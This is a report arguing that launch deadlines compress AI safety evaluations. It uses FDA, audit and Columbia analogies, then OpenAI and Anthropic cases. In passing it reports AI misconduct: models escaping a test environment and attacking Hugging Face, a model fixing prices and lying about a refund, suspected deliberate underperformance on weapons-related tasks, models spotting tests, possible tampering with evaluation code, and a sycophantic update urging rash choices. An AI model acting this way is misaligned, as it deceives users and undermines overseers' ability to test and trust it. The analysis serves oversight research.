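Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts at a certain request. Testers who make 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a deadline leaves time for only 25 attempts, the chance falls to about 40%. A team that sees nothing can truthfully say so in the system card, and the wording might be the same after either test, although the larger test was much better.

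Rushed tests for dangerous abilities also tend to make a model look safer than it is, and that result lets the launch go ahead. Testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full abilities. A hurried team is therefore more likely to miss an ability the model has than to wrongly report one it lacks.

Lack of time can bias interpretation in the same way. A busy team will check an alarming result for errors because it threatens the launch, but may not check a reassuring result that could be just as faulty. If a question is still open on the last day, someone has to decide whether to launch anyway. A company that requires proof of danger before it will delay has already decided to launch in that situation, perhaps without realizing it.

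All of this can happen without a bonus, a threat or a dishonest employee, so an investigator who looked only for lies, as prosecutors did at Volkswagen, could miss most of the damage. To find out whether it happens in practice, researchers have studied professions that check other people's work.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that help the agency hire reviewers, and in return it aims to decide on most applications within a set number of months. The deadline is only for a decision, so reviewers who are unsatisfied can still reject an application or ask for more evidence.

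Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals bunched up shortly before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

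Both estimates are very imprecise because such events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 5.5 ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with either a small difference or a very large one. FDA staff also disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal that year.

The drugs themselves could explain part of the difference. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review than a clear case, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches. Such a drug might have caused trouble even after an unhurried review. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other co-authors, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines cut into discussion late in the review. This makes it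 more plausible that the deadline itself has an effect, though Carpenter led both studies and the same finding from an independent team would be more convincing.

FDA reviewers work for a regulator and earn nothing from a drug's sales. If deadlines weaken even their reviews, deadlines can weaken testing without a commercial motive, and testers employed by the company that wants to launch might be more vulnerable. However, Congress backed the FDA's deadlines and the agency could not simply move them, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own launch date and can postpone it. The drug study also relied on public records of withdrawals and warnings to identify, years later, the approvals that had gone wrong. A comparable study of AI models would need a consistent record of harm after release.

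### Audits with fewer days

A better way to separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the case is to find an outside rule that shortens everyone's schedule at once. American companies listed on a stock exchange must file an annual report with audited accounts, and they used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to do so. From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, cut this to 75 days for larger companies, and later to 60 for the largest.

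In *Audit Time Pressure and Earnings Quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that the quality of companies' reported earnings fell when new deadlines forced auditors to finish sooner. Earnings quality means roughly how well a company's reported profit reflects its actual business. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from signs such as unusually large accounting adjustments.

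The design addresses one weakness of the drug study, since the auditors' loss of time was not caused by a particular client being difficult. But the earlier date also gave the companies' accountants less time to prepare the figures, so some of the decline may have come from worse accounts rather than worse audits. Low earnings quality is also very different from fraud, and most companies with unusual adjustments have not deceived anyone.

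Auditors resemble outside evaluators of AI models more than they resemble a developer's own testers, because they check a client's work, depend on the client for information, and reach conclusions that other people rely on. Professional standards, inspections and the threat of lawsuits also push auditors to be careful, but the study suggests that these did not fully make up for the lost days. An evaluator with weaker safeguards would have less reason to be confident in work done with less time. The study cannot show how much time is enough. Some audits and safety evaluations may be given more time than they need, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse.

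### The date on NASA's screensaver

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had come loose before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had kept flying partly because of schedule pressure.

NASA had committed to launching Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The agency had overspent on the station and needed to show the government that it could keep to a plan. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

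In October 2002, foam hit one of the rocket boosters on another shuttle flight. Managers asked for an analysis but let its due date slip until after Columbia's launch, and the flights continued. Columbia was on a science mission and did not visit the station, but stopping flights because of the foam would have delayed the station flights too. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them.

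The board concluded that the fixed date had influenced managers' decisions and that NASA had gradually accepted more risk to stay on schedule. Managers knew about the foam but had come to regard it as a maintenance problem after seeing shuttles return safely from earlier strikes. This explanation does not require anyone to have falsified a test. An AI developer could make the same mistake as those managers by treating several releases without a disaster as proof that an unexplained test result is harmless, or by promising to investigate it after the next launch.

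An accident inquiry is weaker evidence of cause than the audit study, because the board investigated a flight that ended in disaster and knew the outcome when it judged the decisions. Other shuttles flew under the same countdown and returned safely. The board thought that a rescue by another shuttle or a risky improvised repair might have been possible, but NASA had no tested way to repair the wing in orbit. An AI developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. That makes a rushed launch easier to reverse, but it could also make managers more willing to release a model before the testers have finished. The board recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks on whether managers understood and accepted any extra risk they were taking to keep to it, but it did not ask NASA to give up deadlines.

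## What targets and dates do AI companies set, and how do they reach the staff?

NASA had committed to a launch date in front of the government that funded it. OpenAI has made similar public commitments about research, though it chose the dates itself. On a livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, which The Information described as a very specific prediction. By March 2026, OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Turning the forecast into a goal matters to the staff because they can now fail to meet it.

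### An intern by September

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. OpenAI chose the measurements and judged the result itself. It also wrote the definition of a research intern, which is AI that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including pieces that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

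Some of the measurements concern how much staff use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

In another measurement, which comes closer to a test, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. OpenAI did not say what success rate a system must reach to count as an intern.

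The announcement can still be true, because the definition allows for human direction. But this also makes the goal easy to meet, since a system works under human direction whether it needs correcting once a day or every ten minutes. An employee who thought OpenAI had fallen short in September would have had no failed test to point to and could only have argued about the meaning of a word.

OpenAI does not seem to have shortened the tasks to meet the date, since the March summary also mentions tasks that take a person a few days. The word "autonomous" appears in that summary but not in the September definition, though the journalist may have chosen it. OpenAI itself published the unflattering figure on human help. Overstating the result would also have had a downside, because a company that claims its AI can speed up AI research invites questions about whether it can control the process.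 In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to complete that process safely.

*Research acceleration* does not describe how managers divided the goal among teams or what would have happened if they had missed it. The leaders who had announced the date most clearly had something at stake.

### The "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena, the public leaderboard where Meta had entered its customised Llama 4. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

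The memo was soon linked to a launch date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release up to the 9th, according to a report in The Verge relayed by Sun (2025). The model came out on the 11th, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Some OpenAI employees asked for more time to make the model better, and executives overruled them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. "Better" could mean anything from faster answers to fewer errors, and the article does not mention a request for more safety testing. It is evidence that staff felt schedule pressure and that asking for a delay did not work, but not that OpenAI cut a safety evaluation short.

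OpenAI's executives denied that they had hurried. They told reporters that GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's memo. Simo added that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

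Most of these statements are compatible, since a company can finish a model in November and still release it sooner than planned. They conflict over why the model came out that week. The claims that OpenAI rushed come from unnamed sources, but two newsrooms reported different signs of haste, and executives had an obvious reason to want to appear unhurried. OpenAI probably brought the date forward, though there is little sign that it released an unfinished model.

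In January 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the quality of GPT-5.2's writing. According to Geo News' *Sam Altman admits performance decline in GPT-5.2* (2026), he said the company had chosen to concentrate on intelligence, reasoning and coding, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He was describing priorities rather than a lack of time, but the result resembles that of the proofreading experiment, in which students told to correct one kind of error were more likely to miss the other. Customers noticed the poor writing within weeks, but they would have had more trouble noticing a neglected safety evaluation.

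OpenAI had declared code reds before. *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Bloomberg it does so when it wants to focus everyone's effort on one topic. Staff may take repeated code reds less seriously, or they may rarely get to work at an ordinary pace, and Chen's remark is consistent with either.

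### More users and a higher rank

In October 2025, two months before the code red, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" to all OpenAI employees and linked to a memo with goals. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, which looks more like a target from Wells Fargo. Turley wrote that a new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees cited in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

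OpenAI engineers had already used people's preferences to train the model GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and recorded which they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena, where visitors also choose between two answers. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe, the *Journal* reported.

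GPT-4o became excessively agreeable. Some users fell into delusions while talking to it, and families sued OpenAI. The company says nobody yet knows how far chatbots cause such illness. It had declared an earlier code orange that spring to assign more people to the excessive agreeableness, so it has used this kind of alert for caution as well as for growth.

OpenAI's internal dashboards showed how many daily users GPT-4o added, and managers praised the figures in company-wide meetings and on Slack, the staff messaging service. Wells Fargo also gave staff constantly updated figures, but its reports ranked districts and let each banker check personal sales, while OpenAI's dashboards counted a model's users. An engineer cannot easily invent users as a banker could invent accounts, but can make the model more flattering. Real users then come back for the flattery, so the count rises even though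 the product gets worse for some of the people using it.

In his code-red memo, Altman made a leaderboard position an explicit aim. The top priority was to make better use of user signals, and as an example he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". OpenAI had already adjusted its training to keep user feedback from counting too much. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

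### Bills that do not wait

The user goals stem from a need for money. OpenAI was under "enormous pressure" to justify its valuation and the billions it needed from investors for staff, chips and data centres (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In the summer and autumn of 2025, it signed infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion, and the *Journal* reported that it might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept gaining ground.

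A launch can help a company raise that money. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking commitments from investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing. It told them that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would likely reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributed these figures to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, and reported that OpenAI declined to comment. If the source is right, OpenAI used the release its testers had been examining in August to pitch investors two months later.

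Anthropic's finances show the pressure more clearly because the company had to publish them before going public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice. It has committed to pay about $901 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). About $71 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate.

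Anthropic's income is less certain than its expenses. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025 and that many large clients have no long-term contract. Those clients can leave when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, after OpenAI released Astra and while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. The timing does not prove that OpenAI's release prompted Anthropic's, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI in the third quarter and needed a strong model to recover. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI.

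Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and a private sale raised another $26 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. After the listing, investors' reaction to a delay would be publicly visible in the share price.

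Anthropic has more protection from investors than most listed companies. Thezvi explains that its founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Its legal form also requires managers to weigh shareholders' interests against its public purpose. Before the listing, it held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay the coming year's bills without rushing a launch. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei publicly acknowledged "costly delays" to new models, according to Scripps News, so market pressure had evidently not made delay impossible.

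### From the chief executive to the tester

Data-centre contracts probably affect testers mainly through launch dates, as an exchange at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

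This account comes from a *New York Times* report that DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The reporters had seen messages from the employees raising their concerns. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took any such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. This exchange is the most direct evidence here linking a release date to a particular decision about safety. However, it concerns two employees at one company, and they asked for better monitoring of the tests rather than longer tests.

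Targets also reach staff less directly, through pay. AI companies give staff shares as well as salaries, so employees gain when the company does well. In 2025 Anthropic let employees with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company's Nasdaq listing was expected to create thousands of millionaires on paper, from early researchers to administrative staff.

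A tester with 50,000 Anthropic shares would hold about $4.9 million in stock at the first day's closing price. If postponing an important model lowered the price by 5%, the tester would lose about $243,000 on paper, as would every colleague with the same holding. Wells Fargo's bonuses came to little more than $2 for each extra sale, but a banker acting alone could earn one by forging a signature, while most employees of an AI company cannot move its share price. The incentive is strongest for the few people whose findings could stop a launch, and they also have to face the colleagues whose shares would fall.

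Owning shares can also make employees more cautious, because a disaster after release would lower the price. The effect depends largely on when they can sell. An employee who must wait several years to sell most of their shares has more reason to care about a fault that comes to light a year after launch than one who can sell soon after a smooth launch and keep the gain. According to finanzen.at, some Anthropic shares that would otherwise have been under sale restrictions became tradable on the first day.

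People want admiration even when no pay depends on it. In September 2026 Reuters reported researchers' view that people who build are celebrated more than people who urge caution. That is an opinion about the culture, and other reporting from the same month suggests there is also pressure in the other direction. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying." Employees at several companies then pressed executives to pause development, according to a *New York Times* article in The Irish Times. Someone who asks for more time might disappoint the product team but gain respect among safety researchers.

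Teams also compete for people and computers. At OpenAI, Simo and the finance chief wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while many researchers preferred to work on more advanced AI. Altman's code red memo temporarily gave ChatGPT priority, and he proposed pausing side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. A spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted. Still, team leaders could see from the memo that a project can lose its staff when it stops being a priority, which gives them a reason to show results early.

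None of these accounts describes anything like Wells Fargo's daily quotas. The *Journal*'s article and OpenAI's own post describe goals for the company or a product, and neither mentions an individual quota, a bonus for launching on time or a dismissal for missing a target. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes share awards to Anthropic's executives that depended on time and on the listing going ahead, with no condition about launches or capabilities. Employment terms are mostly private and executives' pay is weak evidence of testers' pay, so individual targets could exist without appearing in any of these sources. But for now, the case for pressure at AI companies has to rely on shared goals and dates, which threaten a particular employee less than a personal quota does.

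### Are the targets impossible to meet honestly?

Volkswagen's supervisors believed that no diesel they could build would both meet the legal emissions limit and sell. AI developers' capability targets seem easier to reach. OpenAI said it had met its research-intern target on time, even though it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the latest models it intended to deploy. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. When scores rise that fast, a researcher who misses a target in one quarter has a fair chance of meeting it honestly in the next.

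This evidence covers only one dated goal and one benchmark, and OpenAI graded itself on both. But an AI developer whose model falls short of a target score can also honestly release it with more modest claims or train it for longer. Volkswagen had no comparable option, because it could not legally sell a car that exceeded the emissions limit. The second of the five conditions, that people have no honest way to meet the target in time, is therefore mostly not met for capability targets on their own.

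A company may be unable to meet a capability target, a launch date and a full set of safety checks all at once. Suppose it plans 60 days of training followed by 30 days of testing. If training takes 10 days longer and the launch date doesn't change, the testers lose a third of their time. The same happens if training finishes on schedule but management moves the launch forward by 10 days in response to a rival. In both cases the researchers can meet their target honestly, but the testers may not have enough time to finish their work.

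On launch day, outsiders can see the date and the benchmark scores, but few can tell which tests the company's staff would have run with another week. Testing time is therefore the easiest thing to cut, and the executives' answer to the two worried employees at OpenAI fits this explanation. A deadline doesn't have to cut checks short, because staff can start testing before training ends. OpenAI wrote in September that it had moved safety work earlier in a model's development and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A company can also add testers, though this helps little when a team is waiting for an outside expert to finish.

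Slowing work on one model doesn't automatically give testers more resources either. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability. Over the following week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the amount for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Being able to move researchers to other models makes it easier for a company to stop work on a dangerous one, but capability research can take up the freed computers before the testers get them.

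## Have safety reviews been shortened to meet launch dates?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, but testers of its later models have had as little as a few days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some shortening is reasonable, because a company can reuse tests built for one model on the next, and many releases are updates to a model that staff already know. The six months may also include more kinds of work than the few days that journalists compare them with. To show that a shorter review was worse, critics need other evidence, such as a test that staff dropped or a problem they missed.

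### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to go through its new Preparedness Framework. The *Washington Post* reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had set.

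Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The testers could tell from the invitation which result their managers expected, although the party itself proves little because OpenAI could have canceled it.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

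The two sides agree on how long the review took and how unpleasant it was, but disagree about whether the haste made the tests worse. The team's representative described preparations that the complaints leave out. In April he had warned OpenAI's leaders that time would be tight, and they agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

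The fallback plan is an important difference from Dieselgate because OpenAI, unlike Volkswagen, could have kept its date and still reported a bad result honestly. However, a fallback protects the public only from dangers that the tests reveal. The hurry also affected the Safety Advisory Group, the board that reads the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders. The team told the group in advance that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Practice runs can speed up a test, but they do little to speed up analysis by people seeing the results for the first time.

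Employees expected GPT-4o to pass the safety review, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated the new procedure as an afterthought in its first major use. The case is therefore good evidence of schedule pressure and a compressed review, but weak evidence that OpenAI missed a danger.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described in a podcast interview a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left about three months before GPT-4o came out, so he can't confirm what happened with that model, but his account suggests it was not the first case of rushed safety work.

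OpenAI did hold back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the company had put off the voice function until the autumn because testing was still going on. Held said OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future.

### Days for o3

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to test OpenAI's new model o3. The eight people it spoke to, some on OpenAI's staff and some from outside groups that test its models, said they would normally get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) added that the company was also devoting fewer resources to the work. The *Financial Times*' sources thought OpenAI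 was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious. The only critic it names is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who was commenting on the industry rather than on o3. He said that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that they were all rushing.

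Eight sources are stronger evidence than three, and some of the eight were outside testers who had seen the process but were not on OpenAI's payroll. The sources were still anonymous, and testers may overestimate the need for longer tests because testing is their job. Their account is more persuasive where it describes specific gaps in the testing.

The most serious gap concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Testers can fine-tune a model on specialised material, such as biology data, to find out how dangerous it could become if someone else did the same. This takes custom data, outside experts and a lot of computing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI wrote that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a certain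 biological task, but it gave no fine-tuning results for any newer model.

Without that test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much more o3 could do after fine-tuning. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. The point about standards is fair, but it doesn't explain why a company would run its most demanding test on its weaker models. Time and cost are possible reasons.

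Testers also evaluated checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training has finished. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints lets staff start early, but later changes get less scrutiny before release. Later that month, OpenAI found that a set of small changes can together have a large effect.

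### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage rash decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked good when staff tested it separately, but the company thought that together they may have weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

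The update then went through four kinds of review. It generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so they did not cover flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it behaved, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off.

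None of these experts had explicitly named flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery before a launch, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers went with the favourable numbers over the experts' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so this case, unlike the other two, is not evidence of shortened reviews. More days of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable results. It might have helped to give the uneasy experts time to work out what was bothering them and build a test for it. OpenAI had precise figures for how much users liked the update but only an impression of what was wrong with it, and it launched without resolving the question.

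OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop a launch. Staff have little reason to protect time for a test that cannot stop a launch. The company promised to let such problems block future launches even when it could not measure them exactly, to give its experts' impressions more weight, and to add a trial with volunteers before some releases.

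### Reports that come late

Developers can also test a model on time and publish the results late. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, calls the safety reports of OpenAI and Google "sometimes belated" and far less detailed than Anthropic's, but he gives no dates for Google's late reports. He thinks every other developer whose work is dangerous enough to matter does much worse on safety than those two. That group presumably includes xAI, though he does not name it there. This is one informed critic's general judgement, and it does not show that either company skipped a test to make a launch.

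Publishing a report late is a problem even when the tests were good, because outsiders have no chance to spot any mistakes in it until the model is already in use.

Anthropic has published late too, although it announced the delay in advance. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that it had prepared the report and would publish it shortly. It published the report within days, on 10 February, but customers were using the model before the public could read the argument that the model was unlikely to sabotage their work.

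### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 contains the clearest admission of time pressure by a developer. Staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". If the model had harmful aims, it could have tampered with the tests. Anthropic warned that while development schedules stay compressed, its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

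Anthropic thought the risk was small this time because it considered such aims unlikely in a model trained by its current methods and had found no evidence of them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. The objection is sound, because part of the evidence for trusting the model came from software the model had helped repair. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, listed this practice among his main concerns.

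Other passages of the card describe work that a less hurried team might have finished:

- One test was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic found that the test had failed to bring out the model's full ability, badly enough to undermine confidence in the results, and it had no replacement ready.
- Staff looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did worse than earlier ones, which can be a sign of deliberate underperformance. Of about 200 tasks, eight showed such a drop. For two of them, both about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic lacked a clear explanation and relied on what it called "a cursory investigation".
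- A check for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning took so many resources that staff ran it on a version from before the end of training, much as OpenAI had done with its checkpoints.

Anthropic does not blame the schedule for any of these, and more time might not have fixed the failed test. It also called the overall assessment its most comprehensive yet, and the card runs to 212 pages. But a team can run more tests while taking less care over each one, as the stock-picking experiment suggests. It is unclear from the card whether that happened here, though the team did disclose that it had not had time to understand two odd results.

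This openness makes comparisons between companies unfair to Anthropic. A developer that published only ten pages would have had no reason to mention a cursory investigation, though its testers might have been more rushed.

### How long outsiders had

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instance of this, but warned that it had covered only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

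Apollo Research, an independent organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic was correcting the published system card on 6 February, so Apollo had at most 13 days between first access and publication. In preliminary tests it saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often included remarks about being tested. Apollo decided it would learn little without designing substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model.

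Of the cases here, Apollo's shows most directly how a launch date can remove a safety check. Apollo ran into an unexpected problem, knew roughly how to address it, and did not do so before the launch. It acted as an honest tester should by giving no verdict, but the release went ahead on time because nothing obliged Anthropic to wait for one.

METR, another independent organisation, used a different kind of evidence to review Anthropic's written argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a disaster by sabotage. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew on the published system card, outside research and METR's own measurements, including preliminary results from tests it had not yet released. Reviewers who work from published documents depend less on days of early access. The review came too late to affect the launch, but it could still influence how Anthropic used the model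 afterwards.

Thezvi wrote about this release that outside testers now get only days, which "is not enough time". He said he would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly. He objects to the procedure because he no longer trusts it to stop a more dangerous successor.

A short test can still be very informative if it finds a problem. In the spring of 2026, the British institute's specialists took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They told the company, which could then fix the flaw. Finding nothing in six hours would have been only weak evidence that the safeguards had no flaw.

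Outside testers sometimes find problems they weren't asked to look for. Andon Labs was measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending business when it noticed the model fixing prices with competitors and lying to a customer about a refund. To catch this, staff had to read what the model did as well as check its final balance, and that reading is easy to skip when time is short.

### Strain at the British institute

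The institute, known as AISI, has about 100 employees. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, or roughly one a month since its creation. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several of its staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* reports that the tight schedule for testing unreleased models had contributed to burnout and low morale. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, four people told the *Financial Times* that testing deadlines were affecting staff. These accounts do not name the people they cite.

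Deadlines were only part of the problem, because staff were also frightened by what the models could do, and a longer schedule would not change that. The report does not identify a test that the institute did badly, but it shows that a launch date set in San Francisco can put pressure on a public body in London that earns nothing from the launch. When a developer decides how many days there are between access and release, it also sets the working hours of its outside evaluators. If experienced testers then fall ill, fewer of them are available to test the next model.

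That same month, the institute faced the possibility of no early access at all. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the report led to questions in Parliament. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. *Politico* then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official defended this as standing policy for American companies' frontier models.

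If the report is right, the British testers were kept out at a government's request rather than because of impatience to launch. The companies could still have waited until both governments had finished testing. In January, the institute at least had three working days to look for problems before the model's public release.

### Did anyone falsify a result?

None of these cases shows a falsified safety result. The anonymous employees and testers do not allege one, nor do the companies describe one in their own accounts. The closest allegation came from former OpenAI staff, who said the company was downplaying risks and not being transparent, according to City AM, but did not point to a particular false statement.

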